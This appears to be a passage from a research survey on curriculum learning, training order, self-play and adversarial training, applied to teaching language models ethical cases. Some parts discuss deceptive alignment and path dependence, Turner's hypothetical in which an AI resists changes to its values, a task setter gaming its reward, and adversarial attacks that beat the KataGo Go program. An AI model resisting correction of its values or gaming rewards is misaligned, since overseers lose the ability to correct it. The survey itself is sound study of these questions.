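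*The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known precise figure for the right difficulty. It considers a learner that must choose between two answers, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. The learner sees a noisy version of the evidence and errs when the noise outweighs the evidence. The error rate is F(−βΔ), where Δ is the strength of the evidence, β is the learner's precision, which increases with learning, and F(x) is the probability that the standardized noise falls below x.

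An example is most useful when a small gain in precision reduces the error rate most. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, that reduction is proportional to

Δ · exp(−β²Δ²/2).

More precision can't help when Δ is zero, because the evidence is worthless, and it adds little when Δ is very large, because the learner already answers correctly. Learning is fastest when βΔ = 1, where the error rate is F(−1), or 15.87%. As the learner improves, the examples have to get harder to keep the error rate there. Precision then grows in proportion to the square root of training time, much faster than it does with examples of fixed difficulty.

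This figure is consistent with the finding that a pass rate of 50% gives the most variance. In a task with two possible answers, a learner can get half the answers right by chance, so a 50% error rate can mean that it is only guessing. When a model writes out a solution to a math problem, guessing rarely works, so a 50% pass rate means that the model can solve the problem, but not reliably. For ethical cases, the best rate would depend on whether the model picks one of two options or writes its own response.

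The rule also assumes that the learner adjusts itself by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the error, and that learning shrinks the noise without changing its shape. With other kinds of noise, the best accuracy falls to 82% or 75%. Wilson and colleagues confirmed the rule in simulations of two simple neural networks and of a model of how monkeys learn to judge motion. They did not train any people or animals, and they left training on batches of examples and tasks with more than two answers to future work. The 85% figure is therefore a result about a class of simple learners, and it would be a mistake to adopt it as a target for a language model.

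Wilson and colleagues also describe a perfect Bayesian learner, which remembers every example and weighs them all by the rules of probability. It would reach the same conclusion from the same examples in any order. If order matters for language models, which learn by gradient descent, that is because they learn imperfectly, and a better training method might reduce the effect.

### An experiment named after deliberate practice

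Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, take their method's name from Ericsson. They trained an image classifier, a network that names the object in a picture, entirely on artificial pictures from an image generator. Their method works as a loop:

1. The generator makes an initial set of pictures, and the classifier trains on them.
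2. When accuracy on a set of real photographs stops improving, the system asks for new pictures.
3. The classifier's current entropy steers the generator towards pictures that the classifier finds uncertain.
4. The new pictures join the old ones, and training continues on random samples from the whole collection.

On ImageNet-100, a standard test with 100 kinds of object, 400,000 pictures made this way gave the same accuracy as 3 million made in advance. On the full ImageNet-1k, with 1,000 kinds, 640,000 pictures gave higher accuracy than 13 million. But accuracy fell when the researchers steered the generator too strongly towards uncertain pictures, probably because some were harmful outliers.

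They also tested the classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for training on ImageNet-100. The results for the fixed artificial set come from an earlier study that trained for more than six times as long, so that comparison is not controlled.

| Test images | Trained on 130,000 real photographs | Trained on 6.5 million artificial pictures, fixed in advance | Trained with the loop, 1.9 million pictures |
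|---|---|---|---|
| Standard photographs | 88.5 | 73.3 | 74.3 |
| Newly collected photographs (V2) | 76.4 | 72.3 | 66.3 |
| Sketches | 37.1 | 42.0 | 52.0 |
| Art and other renditions (R) | 60.8 | 59.4 | 76.6 |
| Photographs that mislead classifiers (A) | 33.5 | 17.1 | 25.9 |

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues emphasise that their method beat training on real photographs by about 15 points on sketches and renditions. But it did worse than real photographs on both unfamiliar sets of photographs, and worse than the fixed artificial set on one of them. Part of the gain on sketches probably came from the generator, since the fixed artificial set also beat real photographs there. These results support the claim that well-chosen examples can improve generalisation, but the improvement depended heavily on the unfamiliar test used.

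The method keeps two parts of Ericsson's idea. It matches tasks to the classifier's present ability and gives prompt feedback in the form of a correct label. It leaves out the teacher's diagnosis. Entropy shows that the classifier is unsure about a picture of a school bus, but not that it relies too much on the colour yellow. The method also has no counterpart to the student's ability to hear her mistakes, and it doesn't repeat an exercise until the classifier has mastered it. In Ericsson and Harwell's later terms, it is closer to purposeful practice than to deliberate practice. The comparison with fixed sets changes which pictures the classifier sees as well as their order, so it can't show the effect of order alone.

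In the experiment, some pictures became harder for the classifier as it learned other things. The researchers tracked pictures that the classifier got wrong when the system added them. It had made fewer errors on these pictures earlier in training, before it had seen them. If ethical cases behave the same way, a list sorted from clear to hard before training would become less accurate as training went on.

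### Repeating failed tasks

Ericsson's batter improves because he faces the same difficult pitch hundreds of times. The closest counterpart in machine learning is Prioritised Level Replay, which Rutherford and colleagues used for comparison. The agent tries random levels of a game, and the system scores each level by how much the agent still seems able to learn from it. The system stores the high-scoring levels and reuses them for training, favouring those with the highest scores and those the agent hasn't played for a long time. A later method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels, so that the agent practises variations.

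None of these systems simply repeats whatever the learner failed. GRPO gets no training signal from a task when every attempt fails, so repeating the task helps only if extra attempts produce a success. Neural networks are also prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins performance on an earlier one, so practising only weaknesses risks damaging what the model can already do. Returning to old tasks can reduce this risk.

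Repetition turns into memorization when the model gets better at the repeated cases but not at new cases of the same kind. Developers need new cases to detect this, because the pass rate on a repeated case is 1 whether the model has memorized it or mastered it. The image experiment used separate photographs for this check, and the system added new pictures when accuracy on those photographs stopped rising. Each addition temporarily increased training errors but improved accuracy on the photographs.

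Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that neural networks have often failed at a skill because their training neither rewarded it nor gave them a chance to practise it. For instance, networks forget earlier tasks when the training objective measures only the current one. The remedy is to train networks on many short episodes that each require the skill itself, which makes memorization useless. Each episode contains some demonstrations, a new question and the desired answer.

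Their clearest example is the ability to combine known words in new ways. In one episode, the network is shown that "jump" means B, "jump twice" means B B and "skip" means A, and has to work out "skip twice". In the next episode, the words have different meanings, so remembering that "jump" means B doesn't help, and the network has to learn how "twice" works. Networks trained this way reached high accuracy on standard tests of this ability, which researchers had long considered a weakness of neural networks.

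Practice in ethics could follow the same plan. The model could see the bookkeeping case again with a different debt, a different person harmed and a different reason to keep quiet, so that it could get every version right only by attending to honesty. Irie and Lake say it remains to be seen whether their approach covers AI safety and alignment. They also expect a network that has practised breaking some problems into steps to fail on very different problems. Varied practice can prevent the model from memorizing cases, but the skill it learns may still be as narrow as the digit memory of Ericsson's student.

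### When hard examples do harm

In GRPO, a task that is far too hard wastes computing time but doesn't change the weights. In preference training, such a task can make the model worse. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in DPO, which trains on pairs of responses.

They first checked that some pairs are harder than others. They trained models on different parts of the data and recorded when each model learned to tell the better response from the worse one in pairs it had not trained on. The models learned the pairs in a very similar order across runs. To rank a whole dataset with less compute, they trained models on half of it and measured their error on the other half, which gave nearly the same ranking.

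They then trained four models on two datasets in three ways: on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easier 50% or 60% in random order. The models trained from easy to hard improved until they reached the difficult pairs, then got worse. The models trained only on easier pairs did about as well as the sorted models had after training on the same pairs. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from leaving out the hardest pairs, and little from the order. In the comparison between the two copies, the ordered copy could therefore do better just because developers dropped the hardest ethical cases while designing the curriculum.

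Mislabelling may explain part of the harm from the hardest pairs, but probably not all of it. The harm was greater in the dataset known to contain mislabelled pairs. However, when Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40%, performance still fell. That is weak evidence against mislabelling, because if a third of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would correct that third and make the rest wrong. A second test is more convincing. It reversed only the labels that a separate reward model classified as wrong, and this brought only small gains.

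The researchers think the pairs were too hard for the models. Among three sizes of the same model, the smallest did best with the easiest 64% of the data and the largest with the easiest 81%. A model also did slightly worse with a difficulty ranking from a smaller model than with its own. Both results support Ericsson's view that the right difficulty depends on the learner.

Leaving out the hardest half of one dataset raised two models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, by about 10 and 16 percentage points compared with ordinary DPO. The method favours long answers, which judges tend to prefer, but gains of about 7 and 12 points remained after correcting for length. These tests measured general helpfulness, so they don't show whether hard moral cases harm a model's conduct.

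The DPO loss suggests why hard pairs can do damage. The loss on a pair is −log σ(d), where σ is the S-shaped function from the formula for test performance, and d measures how far training has moved the model towards the better response and away from the worse one. Each pair pushes on the weights with a strength proportional to σ(−d), which is 0.12 when d is 2, 0.5 when d is 0, and 0.88 when d is −2. The pairs the model gets most wrong therefore push hardest, whether or not it can learn anything general from them. If it can't, it may fit them through superficial features such as length or tone.

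## Easy-to-hard, random and mixed training order

When Gao and colleagues trained models on preference pairs from easy to hard, most of the benefit came from leaving out the hardest pairs. Research on curricula often has trouble isolating the effect of order, because a curriculum can also change which examples a model trains on and how often each one appears. To test order alone, researchers have to vary the sequence while keeping the examples and the number of exposures to each the same.

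A curriculum can change how often a model sees each case as well as the order, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer sorts the thousand ethical cases into four levels of 250 and has time for 4,000 exposures. A common kind of curriculum adds harder cases in stages, so the model spends 1,000 exposures on the easiest level, 1,000 on the easiest two, 1,000 on the easiest three, and 1,000 on all four. On average, it sees each of the easiest cases more than eight times and each of the hardest once. With ordinary shuffling, it sees every case four times. If the curriculum produces better results, the extra practice on easy cases could be the reason. A fair comparison would use the same 4,000 exposures, including the repeats, in random order.

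### When order can matter

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. If the loss is convex with a single lowest point, it is shaped like a bowl, and training that continues until it reaches the bottom ends in the same place regardless of the order of the examples (LeDoux, 2026, *The Order Is The Message*).

A model with a single weight w shows how training order can affect the result and how that effect can disappear. Suppose case A has the loss (w − 1)²/2 and case B has the loss (w − 3)²/2. These are lowest at w = 1 and w = 3, and their average is lowest at w = 2. Each training step moves w downhill by the slope of the loss times a step size η. With η = 0.5 and a start at w = 0, training on A and then B takes w to 0.5 and then 1.75, while training on B and then A takes it to 1.5 and then 1.25. After one pass, each run is closer to the minimum of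 its last case than the other run is. If training continues with gradually shrinking steps, both runs settle at 2.

For small steps in general, the gap between the two results is approximately

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B),

where g_A and g_B are the slopes of the two losses at the start, and H_A and H_B are their curvatures, which measure how quickly the slopes change. In the example, the slopes are −1 and −3 and both curvatures are 1, so the gap is 0.25 × (−1 + 3) = 0.5. It exists because the step on A moves the point at which training measures the slope of B.

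One such gap is tiny in a real model, but a training run contains many of them. LeDoux points out that their total grows in proportion to the number of steps if they all point in the same direction, but only with the square root of that number if their directions are random. Over 10,000 steps, the total is 10,000 times the effect of one step in the first case and 100 times in the second. Shuffling makes the directions random, so most of the effect cancels out.

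A neural network's loss isn't convex. It has many low points, and an early step can determine which one training reaches. Order can also matter if training stops before it reaches any low point, as in the one-pass example, or if later data overwrites what the network learned earlier. The objective may also change between stages, as it does when developers move from pretraining to preference training. Each stage then starts from wherever the previous one ended.

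*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) sorts these effects by how long they last. Training software usually keeps running averages of recent gradients, and an old gradient loses half its influence after log(0.5)/log β steps, where β is the weight on the old average. This takes about 7 steps when β is 0.9 and about 700 when it is 0.999. Effects of data order can last a whole pass through the dataset, and the starting point of a new stage can matter for many thousands of steps. The order of ethical cases can therefore have a lasting effect only if it changes where the weights end up, because its influence on the running averages soon fades.

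Easy-to-hard schedules are particularly risky when the latest training examples have an outsized influence, because they end on the hardest cases. Many hard ethical cases are exceptions, such as one where an assistant should break a confidence to prevent serious harm. A model that finishes on a long run of exceptions like this might break confidences too readily. The usual remedy is replay, or mixing some earlier examples into the later stages.

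### Path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022), a post on the Alignment Forum, defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. With maximum path dependence, the circuits that a network forms early (groups of units that together do one job) last until the end of training and differ from run to run. With minimum path dependence, later training replaces the early circuits, and every run produces much the same model.

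One of their diagrams has two mutually exclusive features, C and D. If the network learns A first, it goes on to learn C, and if it learns B first, it goes on to learn D. Suppose C is a willingness to accept correction and D is a tendency to deceive. The early lessons would then determine which kind of model results, and developers could check halfway through training which one they were getting. In another diagram, a new component E appears late and destroys both C and D, so a good property that looks stable through most of training disappears at the end.

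Hebbar and Hubinger stay mostly agnostic about which picture is right. In an earlier talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger analysed high and low path dependence as separate scenarios because he thought the evidence didn't settle the matter. One reader of the 2022 post noted that induction heads, circuits that let a model continue a repeated pattern, form at about the same point of training in models of many sizes, which counts against path dependence. Another cited "ossification", in which pretraining leaves a network less able to adapt to later data, as evidence for it. A third suggested that some training processes are path-dependent and others aren't, and one of the authors agreed. This view seems the most sensible, and it means that a result about order in one kind of training may not hold in another.

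Strong path dependence would show that the order of the cases matters, but not that easy-to-hard is the right order. The best order might be the reverse, or one that no teacher would think of. Developers could test for path dependence at little expense by comparing several copies trained on different shuffles of the same cases. Large differences between the copies would be good evidence of it, but small ones would be weaker evidence against it, because every shuffle mixes easy and hard cases throughout, unlike a sorted list.

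Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, describes a hypothetical in which staged training establishes a value early. He uses diamonds because they are simpler than human values. An AI first learns about the world from large datasets and from imitating people. Then, while its abilities are still limited, developers reward it for approaching diamonds. Turner expects this to strengthen a simple rule, roughly "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it", which grows into what he calls a shard, a learned influence on decisions that is active in certain situations.

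The tasks then get harder, from walking to a diamond to winning at chess and solving difficult mazes, and each one ends with a diamond and a reward. The diamond shard contributes to every success, so each reward strengthens it, and there is little pressure for a stranger concept to replace it. Eventually the AI understands its own training well enough to avoid changes that would make it value diamonds less. Turner says this isn't his best guess at how advanced AI will arrive, and he lists open questions, including how to make sure the diamond shard forms at all.

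Order is only part of Turner's story, because the later tasks keep rewarding the early value. Trained the same way, the bookkeeping assistant would learn honesty from clear cases and then be rewarded on harder tasks only when it succeeded honestly. If developers taught it honesty first and then rewarded it for closing deals, Turner's story would give little reason to expect the honesty to survive.

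Soares (2022), in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, objects that tasks hard enough to make the AI intelligent would also create other goals, such as understanding the world. The early value might also be a collection of values close to the intended one, such as an attraction to glittering things. When the AI reflects on conflicts between its values, the result could depend on details that nobody can predict. Turner replied that he also expects other values to form, and that a badly formed diamond shard is one of the main ways his plan could fail. But he thinks that an AI deciding mostly on the basis of diamonds would reject any plan to stop caring about them. He assumes that the early value is still dominant when the AI begins to reflect, which Soares doubts, and neither of them had an experiment that could settle the question.

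### From starting small to a large test

Experiments on training order began with much simpler networks. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small network to predict the next word in an artificial language, with sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network failed when he trained it on the full language from the start. He then divided the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each. The first phase had only simple sentences, and the share of complex ones rose by 25 percentage points in each later phase, reaching 100% in the last. The network then learned the language and could handle new sentences.

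Elman also tried keeping the sentences the same and limiting the network's memory, at first to three or four words, then extending it in steps. This worked about as well. He considered it a better model of childhood, since children hear complex sentences from the beginning but have short memories. He got the same failure and successes with different starting weights and settings. But he noted that on some problems a network has to see all the data from the start, because starting with a small part of it leads to the wrong generalisation.

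Rohde and Plaut reported the opposite result in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997) and again in a longer 1999 paper. Their networks learned similar languages without starting small. As they made the languages more like English, for example by limiting which nouns could go with which verbs, starting small became a handicap. They argued that networks of this kind learn simple, short-range patterns first anyway, so the training doesn't need to impose that order.

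Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made "curriculum learning" a standard term in machine learning with a 2009 paper of that name. In one experiment, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart better if it first trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Because these easier shapes were additional examples, the researchers also trained a network on both sets mixed together, and the curriculum still did better. This is evidence that order itself helps, though the task was very simple.

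The largest test came a decade later. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. They used pools of pictures that grew from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or in random order. The random order separates the effect of enlarging the pool from the effect of sorting the pictures. For each order, they tried 180 schedules for enlarging the pool.

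Many of these schedules beat the average ordinary run, but with 180 attempts some would do so by luck. When the researchers compared them with the best results from a similarly large number of ordinary runs, no schedule or order was significantly better. On one of the two main sets of pictures, the best average result came from a pool that grew at random.

Easy-to-hard training did help when training was short or the data was noisy. It made no difference over 17,600 steps, but it gave an advantage over 1,760 steps and a larger one over 352. At 352 steps, a pool that grew in random order also beat ordinary training, so the growing pool explains some of the gain. When the researchers scrambled the labels of 20% to 80% of the pictures, easy-to-hard training won by a wide margin. But the best schedules for 20% and 60% noise never used the mislabelled pictures. That gain came from choosing examples,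 so a developer could get it by filtering the data and then shuffling it.

The experiments also suggest why sorting did so little in ordinary training. Networks of similar design learned the pictures in much the same order across many runs, even when the pictures were shuffled. Showing the easy pictures first barely changed this order, while showing the hard ones first did. Much like Rohde and Plaut's networks, the classifiers already followed an implicit curriculum without any sorting.

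Both exceptions could apply to ethical cases, because fine-tuning on a thousand cases is short and people will dispute some of the answers. A benefit from easy-to-hard order would therefore be less surprising here than in long training on clean data. The developers would still need to find out whether the benefit came from the order or from giving less weight to the disputed cases.

### Tests on language models

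The results from pretraining are the most favourable to curricula. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 1 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. They ordered the text by the age at which people learn its words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of its verbs, and compared each order with random. All the models went through the same sequence of phases, and the curricula mainly changed how long each phase lasted. In the smaller models, random order gave noisier updates. Reversing the verb-variety order removed much of the accuracy it had gained, which suggests that the direction mattered. But the differences in stability shrank as the models grew, and even the largest model is small by current standards.

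*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tries to separate the effect of order from the effect of which examples are used. The researchers took three curricula under which a model had reached its best score early and then got worse. They shuffled the data each model had seen up to that peak and trained again on it. The shuffled versions beat ordinary training on all the data, so leaving out the hardest examples had helped. The ordered versions did better still, which is evidence that order also matters. But the comparison favours the curriculum, because the researchers chose settings and stopping points at which the ordered models had done well.

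In fine-tuning, the evidence is weaker. Vijayakumar, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs that define image classifiers. The curriculum moved from closely similar reference programs to more varied ones. The share of working programs in the model's best round fell from 60% in the first stage to between 33% and 40% in the second. The researchers ran each condition only once, so these results are preliminary.

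Even so, their experiment illustrates how staged training can erase earlier learning. At the most varied stage, only 1 of the curriculum model's 15 programs worked in its best round, compared with 7 for the original model, which had no curriculum. Many of the failed programs lacked standard declarations that the model had produced reliably in the first stage. When the researchers added the missing declarations automatically, both models reached 8 of 15. The curriculum model had apparently forgotten the declarations but kept the harder skill. The forgetting may have come from how the researchers merged each stage's changes into the weights, so the result doesn't show that every curriculum causes it.

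*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* has the best-controlled comparison of training orders. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues used artificial problems whose difficulty they could set exactly, such as word problems that need a certain number of consecutive arithmetic steps. They trained six models on easier problems, using the same number of training updates for each order, and tested them on harder ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems with 11 to 18 steps, after reinforcement learning on problems with 1 to 5.

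| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 69 | 75 | 76 |

On a second type of arithmetic problem, random order was ahead by a point or two at the hardest levels. Hard-to-easy and mixed schedules did no better, and no schedule did better on a set of logic puzzles. The training method mattered far more than the order. Reinforcement learning usually improved performance on the harder problems, while fine-tuning on worked solutions sometimes made it worse than before training.

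The easy-to-hard models also did as well as the others on the easiest problems even though they trained on the hardest level last, so forgetting was not a problem here. This may be because a five-step problem contains the same steps as a one-step problem. Hard ethical cases may not contain the easy ones in this way. For example, weighing a promise against a stranger's safety doesn't obviously give practice in refusing to write a fake invoice.

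Mordig and colleagues limit their conclusion to artificial reasoning problems and medium-sized models, and they acknowledge that order might affect how fast a model learns. Their experiment is still a strong test of the theory behind curricula, because easy-to-hard training should help most when problems build on simpler ones.

LeDoux reports a much larger effect of order in a network trained on arithmetic modulo 9,973 (like a clock with 9,973 hours). The network trained on 0.3% of all possible problems. When it saw these in a new random order on every pass, it got 0.3% of the test problems right after 5,000 passes. With two fixed orders, it reached 99.5% in fewer than 700 passes, while a third, designed to interfere with learning, prevented it altogether. One of the two successful orders was a single random shuffle repeated on every pass, so its success is explained by repetition rather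 than difficulty. The result comes from one independent researcher and an artificial problem, and others would need to reproduce it before anyone relied on it for language models.

Premise 4, that training order has a lasting effect on the model, is therefore true of some training processes. The argument for ethical curricula also depends on sorting by difficulty having a useful lasting effect, and there is little evidence that it does. The best-controlled fine-tuning test found no such benefit, and the pretraining gains came from small models or from a comparison that favoured the curriculum. None of these experiments measured dispositions.

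### Mixed practice in people

Psychologists who study the order of practice have mostly compared blocked with mixed practice. In blocked practice, a learner finishes all the problems of one kind before starting the next. In mixed practice, also called interleaving, the kinds alternate. Learners who use mixed practice often perform worse during training but better on a later test.

In a 2007 experiment by Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor, students learned to calculate the volumes of four unusual solids, practising either one solid at a time (blocked) or all four in mixed order. The blocked group got more problems right during practice (89% versus 60%) but fewer on a test a week later (20% versus 63%). Students in the blocked group knew which formula to use before reading each problem, so they never practised choosing the formula, which they had to do on the test.

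The same could happen with ethical cases. After twenty honesty cases in a row, the learner expects the next one to be about honesty too. Cases that are hard because their moral feature is easy to miss are then no longer hard. The bookkeeping assistant might learn what to do about an underpaid supplier without learning to notice the underpayment.

Matthias Brunmair and Tobias Richter combined 59 studies in their meta-analysis *Similarity Matters* (2019). Mixing had an average advantage of 0.42 standard deviations over blocking, which would put the average learner who practised in mixed order ahead of about 66% of those who practised in blocks. The advantage was 0.67 for learning to recognise painters' styles and 0.34 for mathematics. Expository texts showed no significant effect, and for words, blocking was better by 0.39. Mixing helped more when the kinds being learned were easy to confuse.

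There are exceptions in physical skills as well. Mixing has less effect on complex movements, and sometimes none, probably because learners first need to repeat and refine a difficult movement. This fits Ericsson's emphasis on repetition. A beginner may benefit from practicing something new on its own for a short time before mixing it with other skills.

These studies vary the kind of problem and not its difficulty, so they don't show that easy-to-hard order is harmful. A teacher can mix the kinds and still make the problems harder from week to week. However, sorting by difficulty can accidentally group problems of the same kind together. If most of the clear cases are requests for help with fraud and most of the hard ones are conflicts of loyalty, sorting from clear to hard also sorts by subject. Random order avoids this because it is a form of mixed practice. It also protects a neural network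 from forgetting, since no kind of example is absent for long.

An easy-to-hard schedule for ethical cases should therefore include every kind of duty at each level and keep returning to earlier cases. Otherwise, if it does worse than random order, the cause might be the grouping of similar cases rather than the order of difficulty. In people, the advantage of mixing often appears only after a delay, so a teacher who judged by performance during practice would choose the worse schedule. A model doesn't forget while idle, but further training can change it much as time changes a student, so developers should compare the copies trained in each order again after both have trained on something else.

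## Self-play and adversarial training

In the experiments on training order, researchers fixed most of the curricula before training began. Self-play and adversarial training need no fixed schedule, because each new task depends on what the model can currently do. In self-play, a model trains against itself or a copy. In adversarial training, it trains on inputs that an attacker finds by searching for the current model's failures.

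Self-play and adversarial training differ in who sets the tasks and what the setter is rewarded for. A self-play opponent is rewarded for beating a learner that keeps improving, so it has to become good at the game. An attacker is rewarded whenever the learner fails, so if the learner is a frozen copy of one program, the attacker can win with a single trick that works against no other program.

A setter can also be rewarded for choosing tasks of the right difficulty. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a game in which the setter does best when the solver succeeds rarely but not never. It shows that a clever enough setter could collect this reward while the solver learned nothing useful. For instance, it might ask the solver to guess a random number from one to ten, which the solver would get right about 10% of the time however long it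 trained. Rewarding the setter for the solver's regret would rule out this trick, because no policy could guess any better and the regret would be zero.

### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. Its training repeated the following steps:

1. A neural network, at first with random weights, looks at a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning.
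2. Before each move, the program searches through ways the game might continue, using the network's outputs to decide which ones to explore. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
3. The program chooses moves in this way for both sides until the game ends.
4. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the choices of the search, and its estimates closer to the actual result.
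5. The improved network plays the next games.

The only outside feedback is the result of the game, which arrives after the last move. The search also gives the network a target for every move. This is roughly like Ericsson's musician comparing what she played with how the passage should sound.

In self-play, a learner plays against a copy of itself. The copy is about as strong as the learner, so the learner wins about half its games at any skill level. The variance of a pass/fail result, p(1 − p) where p is the success rate, is greatest when p is one half. Self-play therefore keeps the difficulty matched to the learner's ability without anyone having to measure it.

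*Learning to Play* describes self-play as a natural curriculum, with examples ordered from easy to hard, and adds that training this way is faster than training on a database of games. But the two methods use different games as well as a different order. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to save every game from a self-play run and train a new network on the same games in random order.

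An evenly matched opponent doesn't guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always chooses rock and trains against a copy of itself will learn to choose paper, then scissors, then rock again. It can repeat this cycle forever and remain as easy to beat as it was at the start. Idealised forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, but practical versions may not.

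Many systems therefore use more than one opponent. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts plain self-play, in which the only opponent is the current version, with systems that keep a pool of opponents. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained against past versions of itself as well as the current one. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, trained in a league that in effect added adversarial training to self-play, because it included "exploiters", agents that learned to find weaknesses in the others.

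### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss on its examples. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker can find:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ; x′, y) ].

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an example and y is its right answer. S(x) is the set of altered versions of x the attacker may use, L is the loss, and E is the average over all examples. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant has losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 2.5 on three wordings of the underpaid supplier case. Ordinary training on all three would try to lower the average loss of 1.0. Adversarial training would try to lower the highest loss, 2.5, until another wording had the highest loss, and then work on that one.

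The formula assumes that every version in S(x) has the same right answer. This is easy to ensure for photographs, because slightly changing a few pixels doesn't turn a cat into a dog. But in an ethical case, a small change of fact can reverse the right answer. For example, if the supplier had agreed to the lower price, there would be no underpayment to report. An attacker that made this change but kept the original answer would train the model to make a mistake.

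The formula also assumes that the attacker finds the maximum. Real attackers find only the failures their search reaches, and the model may have others.

Training on the strongest attacks an attacker can find isn't always best. In 2020, Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues proposed friendly adversarial training for image classifiers. Their method trains on the altered image with the smallest loss, rather than the largest, among those the classifier gets wrong by at least a certain margin. In practice, the search alters an image in small steps and stops soon after the classifier first makes a mistake. As training continues, the search can go a little further past that first mistake, so the attacks become stronger as the classifier improves.

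Zhang and colleagues argued that the strongest attacks can move a picture of a cat deep into the region that the network classifies as dogs. Training the network to label this picture correctly then distorts what it has learned about ordinary dogs. When trained on milder attacks, their classifiers lost less accuracy on ordinary pictures and resisted strong attacks about as well. The harm from the strongest attacks resembles the harm from the hardest preference pairs in DPO, and the result fits Ericsson's advice to practise just beyond one's present ability. But the evidence concerns small changes to pictures, and attacks on a model's ethical judgement may work differently.

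### Strength and robustness in Go

Go is a good test of whether self-play makes a model robust, because the game is adversarial and Go programs are far stronger than people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero.

An untrained attacker would have lost nearly every game, so the researchers gave it a curriculum. The attacker first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. In later stages, KataGo also searched more before each move. The researchers didn't compare this order with any other, but the curriculum is a practical example of a learner starting on tasks it can sometimes solve.

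The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the protected program, and it learned to win by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often the estimate fell only one move before the capture.

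Amateurs can beat this attacker, so it doesn't win by playing Go well. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned its strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but with further training it found variants that worked. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type used in most language models, in case the old design caused the weakness. The table gives the win rates of ring attackers. For the December 2023 network, the figure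 at the larger amount of search comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute that ran the study.

| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more positions | 65,536 | 56% |
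| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. A fresh attacker beat the program from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games when the program searched 512 steps per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also took little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. Still, Tseng and colleagues found a successful attack on every defended program, often using a small fraction of the computing that had gone into training the program.

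In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, attributes the weakness to the rarity of rings in self-play. The network sees too few of them to learn how they work, and what it learns about other large groups of stones doesn't carry over. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because an opponent that chooses moves exactly as the learner does may never lead it into unfamiliar positions. The two explanations are compatible, because a copy of KataGo that had never learned when rings are useful or dangerous wouldn't build one.

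Another of their attacks, which did not involve rings, won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 steps per move by exploiting a rule against repeating an earlier position. Wu points out that this rule almost never affects which move is right. The network seems to have learned to ignore it, even in the one arrangement of stones where the rule decides the game. A model could similarly learn to ignore a moral feature that made no difference in nearly all of its training cases.

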